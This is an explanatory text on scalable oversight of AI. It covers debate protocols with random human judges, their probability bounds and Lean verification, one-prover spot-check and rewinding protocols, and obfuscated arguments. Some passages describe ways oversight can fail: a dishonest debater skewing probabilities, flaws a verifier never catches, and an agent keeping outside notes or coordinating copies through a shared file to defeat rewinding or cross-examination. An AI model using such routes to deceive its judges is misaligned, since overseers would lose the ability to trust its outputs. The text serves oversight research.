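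The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the proof is worthless, the model receives 0.24 for admitting it and 0 for claiming that the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the model is rewarded for admitting a failure but always receives more for fixing the proof.

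In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced all human grading with automated checks. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and a majority of meta-verifications had to confirm any problem it reported. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no problem was confirmed, the proof got a score of 1. On competition problems, the system kept revising until a proof passed all 64 checks or it ran out of attempts. Experts confirmed that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

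Repeated checking works very well on flaws that the verifier has some chance of detecting. If each check independently finds a flaw with probability 0.3, all 64 checks miss it about once in eight billion cases. But if the verifier can never detect 1% of flaws, at least 1% of flawed proofs pass no matter how many checks it runs.

When the right answer is known, a developer can test a criticism by its effect on the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticise a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revises. A criticism enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism passes a separate check for relevance. The relevance check is necessary because a strong model may correct itself even after a useless comment.

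### When the human can judge only small pieces

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) answer a related question about a single large piece of work that a human can judge only in parts. For example, an essay might have 10 arguments of 200 words each. The human can reliably judge an outline of 10 points or a passage of 200 words, but not all 2,000 words. One policy chooses the outline, and others write the passages.

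If she gives numerical scores, she only needs to score the passages. Yan and Lipton prove that the total shortfall from the best essays is at most about the sum of the shortfalls on the separate writing tasks, so errors add up rather than multiply. With a standard learning algorithm, the average shortfall halves each time the number of practice essays quadruples. The proof relies on a large bonus for finishing the assigned argument, at least twice the highest score a whole essay could get. Without it, a policy could write an elegant passage that leaves the next one with nothing to build on.

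Comparisons are less informative than scores. If she only says which of two passages is better, she can rank two versions of the same argument, but she never learns which argument deserved a place in the outline. Yan and Lipton show that in some cases no number of these comparisons removes the shortfall, so she also has to compare outlines. She can judge an outline by how well the current writers would carry it out, or by how well perfect writers would. Imagining perfect writers is easier but biases her feedback, and she then needs 16 times as many passage comparisons, instead of four times as many, to halve the part of the error bound that depends on them.

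These guarantees assume that every assigned argument fits in the space allowed, that her feedback on short pieces is reliable, and that the essay's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Under that last assumption, a contradiction between the second and ninth arguments counts only if it lowers the score of one of them. The kind of outline the learned policy starts from also limits how good the policy can be. The guarantees don't cover a chain of increasingly strong systems, where the probability of success at every link has to be calculated by multiplying probabilities.

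## How strategies and chance produce a distribution over outcomes

Once every player's strategy is fixed and every source of chance has known probabilities, each possible transcript has a definite probability, and so does a win for Alice. Multiplying the critic's catch rate by the human's recognition rate in the flawed plan example was a simple case of this rule. Analyzing a debate requires this rule because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

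### The probability of a transcript

Game theorists represent outside randomness as an extra player called chance, which has no payoffs and moves with fixed, known probabilities. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, where chance deals one card to each of two players from a deck of three. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. Suppose player 1 bets half the time when holding a king, and player 2 calls a bet one time in three when holding a queen. Then the transcript "king against queen, bet, call" has probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/36.

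In a debate, the random oracle takes the part of chance. The probability of a transcript z is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

P(z) = P(first move) × P(second move, given the first) × P(third move, given the first two) × …

Each factor depends on the history before it, so the formula doesn't assume the moves are independent. *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019) splits the product into one part for a given player's moves and another for everyone else's, including chance. If Alice changes her strategy, only her part changes. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) points out that the probabilities of all finished transcripts together form the distribution over outcomes. Alice's probability of winning is the sum of P(z) over the transcripts in which she wins.

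A language model's message is a long series of random choices. If each word of a 200-word message had probability 0.9, the whole message would have a probability below one in a billion. Nobody can list all the possible transcripts of a real debate, so exact sums over transcripts are possible only in small models of debate.

Alice could also randomise once, before play, by drawing a complete plan and following it. This usually makes no difference, because for any lottery over plans, some move-by-move strategy gives every transcript the same probability. But the equivalence requires players who remember their own moves, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest questioning a copy of a debater with earlier messages deleted from its context. If the debater chose between two stories by tossing a coin, the copy would have to toss again, and would repeat the original story only half the time. A plan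 drawn before play could specify the same story both times.

### A two-round example

Suppose Alice honestly defends a true claim over two rounds. In each round Bob wrongly challenges her with probability 0.05. A challenge ends the debate, and the judge upholds Alice in 90% of challenges. If Bob challenges neither statement, a final uncertain step decides in Alice's favour with probability 0.8. There are six possible transcripts:

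| Transcript | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge in round 1, judge upholds Alice | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | Alice |
| Challenge in round 1, judge upholds Bob | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | Bob |
| Challenge in round 2, judge upholds Alice | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.04275 | Alice |
| Challenge in round 2, judge upholds Bob | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00475 | Bob |
| No challenge, final step favours Alice | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.722 | Alice |
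| No challenge, final step favours Bob | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.1805 | Bob |

The six probabilities add up to 1. Alice wins with probability 0.045 + 0.04275 + 0.722 = 0.80975, or about 0.81.

Backward induction gives the same answer. After two unchallenged statements, Alice's chance is 0.8. Just before round 2 it is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.805, and just before round 1 it is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.805 = 0.80975. The method is the same as in the earlier version, except that a leaf can hold any probability from 0 to 1, and the value at a chance move is the weighted average of the values of the positions that follow it.

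This calculation also averages over Bob's moves, because his strategy is fixed. To find the value of the game under best play, we take the minimum at his moves instead. The judge accepts with probability 0.9 if Bob challenges and 0.8 if he stays silent, so his best strategy is never to challenge, and the value is 0.8. His mistaken challenges therefore help Alice slightly. A completeness guarantee must hold for every strategy Bob could use, so here it can be at most 0.8. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these probabilities as payoffs in their 2023 model, where Alice receives the probability that the judge accepts and Bob receives 1 minus that.

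With T rounds instead of two, Alice wins with probability 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.95ᵀ, which is about 0.90 after 100 rounds. If the judge upheld her in only 60% of challenges, she would win with probability 0.78 over two rounds but only 0.60 over 100. In a long debate with an overeager Bob, Alice's chance of winning depends almost entirely on how well the judge handles challenges.

In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues studied an extreme case in which one debater always moves uniformly at random. Random play can change a game's value considerably. In the earlier two-move game, where Bob has one winning reply to each of Alice's statements, her probability of winning rises from 0 against a perfect Bob to 0.5 against a random one.

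### The probability monad

A probability monad chains random steps in a program so that the distribution of outcomes can be computed from the program. It has two basic operations. "Pure" returns a given result with certainty. "Bind" takes a distribution over intermediate results and a rule that gives the distribution over next results for each one. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the probabilities of paths that end in the same result.

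In the two-round example, binding one step after another gives:

| | Alice has won | Bob has won | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After round 1** | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| **After round 2** | 0.08775 | 0.00975 | 0.9025 |
| **After the final step** | 0.80975 | 0.19025 | 0 |

The program keeps track of three numbers however many rounds there are, whereas the list of transcripts grows with every round.

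The same program can also run as an ordinary random program. In *Proofs about random programs*, Ledvinka (2025) wrote one program that tosses a fair coin and another that tosses the coin and reverses the result. Each program returns a random yes or no with one monad and represents a distribution with another. Using the second monad, Ledvinka could prove that the two distributions are equal.

In *Probability monad resources* (Blacquiere, 2024), an online discussion, Benedikt Peterseim posted a program for the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 0. The host, who must open a door that is neither the contestant's nor the one with the car, opens door 2. The program computes the exact probability that the car is behind door 1, without sampling. The answer is 2/3 because the host always opens door 2 if the car is behind door 1, but only half the time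 if it is behind door 0. Peterseim notes that exact calculation becomes inefficient for larger examples.

### A machine-checked debate

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean 4 to check their 2023 theorem about debates with a random oracle. Geoffrey Irving, a coauthor, described the code, which is built on two types, in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023).

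`Prob α` is a probability distribution over results of some type α, such as yes or no. It holds finitely many results with non-zero probabilities, along with proofs that no probability is negative and that they add up to 1. `Prob.exp` computes expected values. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected value is the probability of winning.

`Comp s α` is a random program that may query the oracles in a set s. At each point, it can return a result, draw from a `Prob` and continue, or send an oracle a string of bits and continue in one of two ways depending on the answer. The program doesn't contain the oracle, so it can get information about the oracle only by querying it. This makes it possible to prove how many queries a task requires. Irving used the same framework to prove that sorting n items takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons on average (about 6.9 for five items), even for a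 program that uses randomness.

Three short functions define the debate:

1. `step` extends a record of bits by one. Alice states a probability p that the next bit should be 1, and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the program draws the bit with that probability and adds it to the record. If he rejects, the judge, whom the code calls Vera, gives a verdict and the debate ends.
2. `steps` starts from an empty record and repeats `step` a given number of times. Once Vera has given a verdict, it passes that verdict along unchanged.
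3. `debate` runs all the steps. If Bob never rejected a probability, the last bit is the result, and otherwise Vera's verdict is.

The two-round example has the same form. Bob rejects with probability 0.05 at each step, Vera upholds Alice with probability 0.9, and the last bit of an unchallenged record is 1 with probability 0.8.

### Why finite support, and why separate counts

Lean's mathematical library already had a type for distributions with infinitely many possible results, but their expected values can be infinite. If a payoff of 2ᵏ has probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each term contributes 1 and the sum is infinite. A proof that uses an expected value must therefore first show that it is finite, which is automatic when there are finitely many results. Irving wasn't certain that a new type was the right choice, but found these finiteness proofs annoying enough to avoid.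 A more general construction, the Giry monad, also covers continuous distributions. It works only with types that carry extra mathematical structure, so it doesn't fit Lean's usual notation for chaining steps, which has to accept every type.

Because `Prob` has finite support, it cannot represent a uniform choice among infinitely many numbers. This matters for the published protocol, in which Alice and Bob generate each random bit together. Each names a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is also uniformly random. The Lean version instead draws the bit from an outside source, so it does not verify this joint procedure.

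The code also lets a program draw from any finite distribution in one step. A real computer that tosses fair coins cannot produce a probability of exactly 1/3 within a fixed number of tosses, because n tosses give only multiples of 1/2ⁿ. It could keep tossing until it got a usable result, but then its running time would be unbounded. Irving accepts this difference from real computers because it makes many theoretical results easier to state.

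Alice, Bob and Vera consult separately labelled copies of essentially the same oracle, so that their queries can be counted separately in the proof. This matters because only Vera's queries require human labour. Irving also expected later results to need oracles that differ, for example to represent rules of thumb that a machine has and humans lack.

The theorem guarantees that when the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and that when the claim is false, a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob. It assumes that small changes in the oracle's probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. The paper makes this assumption for all questions at once, but the Lean version needs it only for the question under debate, so its theorem is slightly stronger. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate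 formalization*, the code doesn't cover memory use and counts only oracle queries as time. Some constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those in the code.

Lean checks that the theorem follows from the definitions. People still have to judge whether the definitions describe a real debate, and the code does not show that a trained model would behave like the honest Alice. Treating programs with oracle access as distributions is also useful outside debate. *Machine-Checked Cryptographic Proofs in Lean* describes VCVio, a library that does this to prove properties of cryptographic protocols.

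### Good events and the union bound

When the exact sum is too hard to compute, a proof can use a "good" event G that makes the game easy to analyse. Alice's probability of winning is at least P(G) × P(win, given G) and at most P(win, given G) + P(not G). The union bound helps to put an upper limit on P(not G), because the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent.

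In the two-round example, the union bound gives a probability of at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 that Bob challenges at least once (exactly 0.0975). Alice's chance of winning therefore lies between 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90. The range is wide because the lower bound counts every challenged debate as a loss and the upper bound counts every one as a win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same approach for a debate of T rounds. In each round, an honest Alice estimates a probability by sampling. She takes enough samples that each estimate has at most a 1/(50T) chance of being too far off, which is one in 50,000 for a debate of 1,000 rounds. All the estimates are then close enough with probability at least 0.98. The number of samples per round grows only with the logarithm of 100T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million raises that number by 60%.

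The proof then works backwards through the good histories. It starts from the 2/3 probability that the original computation gives the right answer and subtracts 1/150 for small errors in good estimates. It then multiplies by 0.98 to account for the chance of a bad estimate, and by 0.98 again for the chance that the judge errs after a challenge. The result is about 0.634, which is enough to guarantee 3/5.

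### When each round depends on the last

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who decides whether to accept a language model's claim by running a series of checks. Suppose that in each check, whatever happened before it, an honest model answers adequately with probability at least a, and the person then carries out the check correctly with probability at least c. A true claim then survives n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. The checks needn't be independent, because both bounds hold regardless of what happened earlier.

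A running score can limit the chance that a person accepts a false claim. The score starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the person divides the score by the highest probability with which a false claim could have passed that check. If that probability is one half, the score doubles. A failed check ends the review, and the person accepts the claim once the score reaches a set level, say 20. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises, however the model adapts its answers. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to at most one in 20. In the same way, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20.

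Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices. Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector, and it catches a wrong product at least half the time. With the human error rates they assume, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. They put the chance of a mistake in doing the whole multiplication by hand at 6.2%. The comparison depends on such assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would be about as unlikely as the five checks to accept a wrong product, and less likely to reject a right one.

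Random checks work much less well when a flaw is confined to one place. In another example, a reviewer checks a conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement at a time. If one of 100 requirements is broken, each check finds it with probability 1/100, and reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 299 checks, while going through the whole list takes only 100. An opponent who knows which requirement is broken can point to it, and the judge then needs only one check.

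### Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent results strays far from its expected value. If each result lies between 0 and 1 and the expected value is p, the average of n results is p − t or lower with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The same bound applies to an average of p + t or higher. A researcher who runs 1,000 independent test debates can therefore be 95% confident that the observed win rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one.

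Chernoff bounds use more information about the distribution than Hoeffding's inequality does, and they are much tighter for rare events. Suppose a judge misreads one transcript in 1,000 on average, and we want to bound the probability of ten or more misreadings in 1,000 transcripts. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.85, while a Chernoff bound gives less than one in a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof uses a simplified Chernoff bound that is looser than Hoeffding's bound. To estimate a probability to within 0.1, with at most a 1% chance of a larger error, their bound requires 1,590 samples and Hoeffding's requires 265. Their protocol therefore uses about six times as many samples as it needs, but the theorem is still valid.

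### Amplification by majority

A guarantee of 3/5 is too weak for most purposes, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict strengthens it. If Alice wins each independent run with probability 3/5, the majority is wrong only if her share of wins is one half or less, which is at least 0.1 below the expected share. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to e^(−0.02n) for n runs. This is below 1% once n exceeds ln(100)/0.02 ≈ 230.3, so 231 runs are enough. The same number of runs gives the same limit on the probability of accepting a false claim that wins each run with probability at most 2/5. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation suggests that about 130 runs would be enough.

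The number of runs required depends strongly on how far the win probability exceeds one half. About 25 runs are enough at a win probability of 0.81, as in the two-round example, but Hoeffding's bound gives about 23,000 at 0.51. Each run needs its own judgements, so 231 repetitions can require up to 231 times as much human labour.

### When repetition is not independent

The runs don't have to be strictly independent. A majority vote over 231 runs is still enough if Alice's chance of winning each run is at least 3/5 whatever happened in the earlier ones. Bob may remember the earlier runs and adapt to them, because the completeness guarantee holds for any strategy he uses. But the oracle has to answer afresh each time, because a judge who misunderstands a question in the same way on every run repeats the mistake in every verdict.

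The debaters can also repeat an error across runs, just as a verifier keeps missing a flaw it can never detect. If the models always choose the most likely next word and the judge's answers are also fixed, all 231 transcripts are identical, and the other 230 give the developer no information beyond the first.

Amplification by majority vote needs a win probability above one half on each question, and a high average win rate doesn't guarantee this. Suppose honest debaters win 60% of debates overall, with a 90% win rate on half the questions and 30% on the other half. After 231 runs per question, the majority is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. Its overall accuracy is about 50%, worse than the 60% from a single run. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues define completeness and soundness for every input rather than as averages.

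Developers can check for this by running each question twice. If every question had a 60% win rate and the runs were independent, the two verdicts would agree 52% of the time, compared with 70% in the mixed case. High agreement therefore suggests that further repetition may not help, although it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

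## Debate when the judge's answers are random

The 2018 theorem on perfect debate may require the honest debater to simulate more steps than any computer could run, and it requires the judge to always give the same answer to the same question. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published protocols that avoid both problems. They call these protocols doubly efficient because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, and the number of times the judge consults people need not grow with the length of the task. The dishonest debater is more likely to lose than to win, even with unlimited computing power.

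Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and writes a list of instructions: search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Deciding whether a study is clearly flawed takes judgement, so that step is a question to the oracle. People will disagree about the answer, which the paper models as that of a randomly chosen person.

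Formally, the instructions are a program M that runs for T steps and writes one bit at each step, and the last bit is its answer. The correct answer is yes if M would end in yes at least two thirds of the time, and no if M would end in yes at most one third of the time. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the probability of yes is between one third and two thirds.

### Cross-examination

If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, a protocol like the earlier one for circuits is enough. Alice writes out everything M does, Bob names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If the step is an oracle question, the judge asks a person once. Alice and Bob each need to run M only once.

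This protocol belongs to a family that allows cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. The judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript, and she and both debaters may question copies of either debater that cannot communicate with each other. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on study 12. The judge can ask a copy of Alice about study 12 without revealing why it matters, and compare the copy's answer with Alice's. Alice therefore has to settle on one complete account in advance, even if nobody reads most of it. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions where a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long.

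### One round of the protocol

With a random oracle, a single answer can't be wrong in the same way. If 75% of people would call a study flawed, both answers are possible, and Alice could pick whichever suited her at each step. The protocol therefore makes her state a probability and takes the choice of the bit away from her. Each of the T rounds goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
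2. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. An honest debater's copy picks its number uniformly at random.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the game, and should do so if p̂ is wrong.

If Bob never stops the game, the last bit is the verdict. If he does, the judge asks the oracle the disputed question many times and compares the share of 1s in the answers with p̂. Alice wins if the two differ by less than 1/(4d), where K measures how sensitive M is to small errors and d is 150K, rounded up.

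In the caffeine review, Alice might say that a person would call a certain study flawed with probability 0.75. If the copies supply 0.62 and 0.57, the sum is 1.19, and its fractional part is 0.19. That is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out. Using copies prevents either side from seeing the other's number first. If Alice knew that Bob's number was 0.62, she could choose 0.2, get 0.82 and keep the study in.

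If Bob objects to the 0.75, the judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if very nearly three quarters of them say yes, and loses if only half or as many as nine tenths do. Her number is a forecast of what people would say, and the protocol never determines whether the study is actually flawed.

### Why small errors matter

The judge can only estimate probabilities, so she has to tolerate small errors, and Alice can make a small error in her own favour at every step. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a randomly chosen reader approves each one. If every clause has a 99.8% chance of approval, the contract passes with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If Alice claims 99.98% for each clause, the contract appears to have an 82% chance of passing. Each lie is only 0.18 percentage points, and the judge would need roughly 2,500 answers about a single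 clause to catch it reliably, compared with 1,000 answers to go through the whole contract once.

Errors of about 1/T per step can add up to a large change over T steps. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that M is K-Lipschitz. This means that if the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ, on any number of questions at once, the probability that M outputs yes changes by at most K × δ. In the contract example, K is at least 380. Every program that runs for T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but the protocol saves human labour on long tasks only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

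Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population. The average answer has a K of 1, since an error of 0.1% in everyone's probability of saying yes moves the average by 0.1%. Whether an odd number of people say yes is far more sensitive to such errors. If 1,000 people who were certain to say no each have a 0.1% chance of saying yes instead, the probability of an odd count rises from 0 to 43%. The sensitivity of a majority vote lies in between. With an evenly divided public, K grows with the square root of the number of voters and is about 8 for 101 voters. If 60% of the public would vote yes, K stays below 10 however many people vote.

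They argue that a question this sensitive is hardly worth asking, since nobody can measure human opinion precisely enough to answer it. That is convincing when the question is whether a count is odd or even, but less so for contracts. They use contracts as an example because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, and a client can sensibly ask whether every clause is right.

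### The theorem and its proof

For a K-Lipschitz program, the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, the guarantees that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean. The costs grow as follows, where l is the length of an oracle question:

| | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| **Honest debater's computing time** | K² × T × log T |
| **Judge's computing time** | K² + l × log T |
| **Human answers** | K² |

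The figure 3/5 is a probability of success. Irving says its exact value doesn't matter as long as each side's probability of success exceeds one half. Repetition can then raise that probability further above one half.

The proof uses the fact that a debate Bob never stops is a run of M with a different oracle. Each bit is 1 with exactly the probability Alice stated, as if people answered that way. If all her probabilities are within 1/d of the true probabilities, then by the Lipschitz condition the chance of a yes changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

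Suppose first that the claim is true and Alice is honest. She estimates each probability to within 1/(8d), with a small chance of a larger error. In the published protocol, Bob sees each bit before deciding whether to stop the run, so he can wait until the bits favour Alice and then stop. But the judge upholds an accurate probability at least 98% of the time. Stopping therefore leaves Alice with at least a 98% chance of winning, so it helps Bob only when her chance is already higher than that. After allowing for all these errors, Alice wins with probability above 3/5.

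Now suppose the claim is false and Bob is honest. He makes his own estimate of each probability and stops the game if Alice's number differs from it by at least 1/(2d). That is twice the judge's tolerance, so that when he stops because of a real error, the judge will almost certainly agree with him. For K = 1, d is 150 and there are three cases:

| Alice's error in a round | What Bob does | Effect |
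|---|---|---|
| **Under 0.25 percentage points** | Almost never stops | The run continues with a harmless error |
| **0.25 to 0.5 points** | May or may not stop | If he stops, he wins at least 98% of the time. If not, the error is still below 1/d |
| **0.5 points or more** | Almost always stops | Alice wins with probability below 1/25 |

Alice would win with probability at most 1/3 if she reported the true probabilities. Her tolerated errors add at most 1/150. The proof adds 1/25 to cover the chance that a large lie succeeds, and 1/50 to cover the chance that Bob stops by mistake in some round. The total is exactly 2/5.

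### Twenty million answers

With K = 1, the judge samples the oracle 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million times. In the caffeine review, she would need that many answers about one study, and Alice would win only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of them were that the study is flawed. Doubling K quadruples the number of samples.

The judge could instead carry out the instructions herself, asking one person each question, and be right at least two thirds of the time. The protocol therefore saves human labour only on tasks with more than 20 million judgements. The theorem shows that, for a fixed K, the number of human answers needed does not grow with the number of judgements, so a task with a trillion judgements needs no more human answers than one with a billion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates the protocol with these constants rather than the more reliable ones in the Lean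 code.

Much of the 20 million comes from looseness in the proof. With Hoeffding's inequality and d = 12K, the same argument needs about 21,000 answers for K = 1, but the guarantees weaken to about 0.56 and 0.48. These are still on the right sides of one half, though reaching a confident verdict takes many more repetitions.

The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately, which is a harder problem. In a debate of 1,000 rounds with K = 1, an honest Alice samples up to 50 million answers per round. She predicts these answers herself, so they require no human labour, but they have to match what real people say. If her model of people is off by one percentage point on some question, more sampling won't help, and she will lose almost every time Bob challenges her there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that they may be assuming the debaters are too skilled, and leave open whether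 approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough.

The debate needs human input only during training. When the system is in use, the two models still debate, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob stops the game.

### When Alice has to supply the plan

So far the researcher has written the instructions. In a second version, she asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice has to produce a plan, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification form a witness, which is supporting evidence that a checking procedure can examine. The procedure checks that every step of the plan is clearly justified, then executes the plan. Alice and Bob debate what the procedure would conclude, under the same rules and with the same guarantees as before.

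If the answer is yes, some witness must pass the check with probability above two thirds. If the answer is no, every witness must fail with probability above two thirds, so Alice gains nothing by searching for a misleading one. The theorem doesn't cover how Alice finds a good witness, and it counts the honest debaters' time only once they have it. A true claim may therefore lack a defence because Alice never found the right witness.

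Both versions require an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. The debate reduces how much of it they read, but the complete argument must exist, and its length can be at most polynomial in the length of the question. A very capable system may reach correct answers without any such argument. For example, a chess program might correctly evaluate a position as winning from patterns it learned over millions of games, without any list of reasons a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this case open. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power would cover more questions, but then a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument whose flaw takes an honest debater exponentially long to find.

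### Why there are two debaters

A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE (the theorem IP = PSPACE). However, the proof doesn't remove the need for an opponent when the question involves human judgement. It translates the question into statements about polynomials, which the judge tests at random points. She would have to ask people about inputs that don't correspond to any real study or contract, and they would have no consistent answers.

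A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Neither does the PCP theorem, which lets a judge check a specially encoded proof by reading three of its bits. The debate theorem does, because its proof only follows a game tree, and this still works when the check at a leaf includes a question to a person. Having two competing provers does not guarantee that a result relativises, since Feige and Kilian's 1997 game had them but its proof also used algebra that doesn't relativise.

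Suppose an AI system claims that an even number of a million human answers are yes, and it has falsified one of them. A judge who checks 1,000 answers at random will find the false one with probability 1/1,000. If Bob points to it, she needs to check only that one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, for essentially this reason, no one-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation with an oracle.

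### What one prover can do

Debate works only if the two models have similar abilities, actually oppose each other, and include one that tells the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on these conditions, so they still want a protocol without Bob. They show that one prover is enough in two special cases.

In the first, the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Alice lists every question and answer in the computation, and proves by ordinary methods that the list leads to her conclusion. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so the judge can find one by spot checks. For ε = 1%, 459 random checks find a wrong answer with probability at least 99%, however long the list is.

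Alice must not be able to change the list once she learns which entries the judge will check. In one protocol, she first sends a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint that would not match if she later changed an entry. The judge then needs about 1/ε human answers, but the guarantee holds only if Alice cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the judge's own computing time then grows with the size of the task. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the number of human answers also grows with the number of layers of dependence.

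In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the judge can check Alice's answers against the oracle with a single query at a random point. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, so this method suits checking work based on a fixed collection of documents. The method does not apply to human judgement, for the same reason that IP = PSPACE does not.

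Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is unreliable, and a developer can add redundancy by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But this helps little with the contract. If 101 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, Alice can reverse the majority on any one clause with at most 51 false answers out of 101,000, which is 0.05%. To find one of them with 99% probability, a spot check has to cover about 9,000 answers, or nine per clause.

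Robustness allows large errors in a few answers, while the Lipschitz condition allows small errors in all of them. A conclusion that depends entirely on one question out of a million isn't robust, because changing that one answer reverses it, but its Lipschitz constant K is only 1. Bob can find that question, while random checks almost certainly miss it. Debate needs neither condition if the oracle always answers a given question the same way.

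*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with a technique similar to cross-examination. The developer saves the state of the AI system just after it has worked out its list. The judge restores that state for each entry she wants to read and asks only for that entry. The system never learns what else she asked, so it cannot adapt its answers to her other questions. For an ε-robust computation, she needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, and a false conclusion passes with probability at most 1/3 before any repetition. After a one-time preparation for each procedure, her computing time depends almost entirely on ε and the lengths of the input and output. The proof holds even against a system with unlimited computing power.

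The experiments used computations that queried an oracle between 256 and 67 million times. The oracle was a small program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge made a median of about 76 queries, with about a one in a trillion chance of error. Random checks can be this reliable with so few queries only if about 30% of the answers behind a false result are wrong, so the test computations must have been much more robust than most real tasks. Because the oracle ran so quickly, the judge saved time only on computations with more than about seven million queries. If humans answered the queries, the judge would save time on much smaller computations.

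The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes that the rewind doesn't erase. An AI agent that can write to an outside file could record each question and read the record after the judge restores the agent's earlier state. Copies of a debater that share such a file could also use it to coordinate their answers, which would defeat cross-examination.

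## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find, and prover-estimator debate

The protocols of 2023 require Alice to write out every step of an argument that people could check. An AI system may reach its answer in far fewer steps, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version people can follow may then be too long for even the AI to produce. The natural remedy is recursion, which avoids writing out the whole argument. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Alice kept splitting whichever claim Bob disputed until the judge could check what was left. A Bob with unlimited computing power always knows which sub-claim to dispute, but a real Bob may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

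Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say where the flaws are. The argument has only a few flawed steps and is too large to search for them at random. Bob can truthfully tell the judge only that each step has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct.

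### A factor that nobody can find

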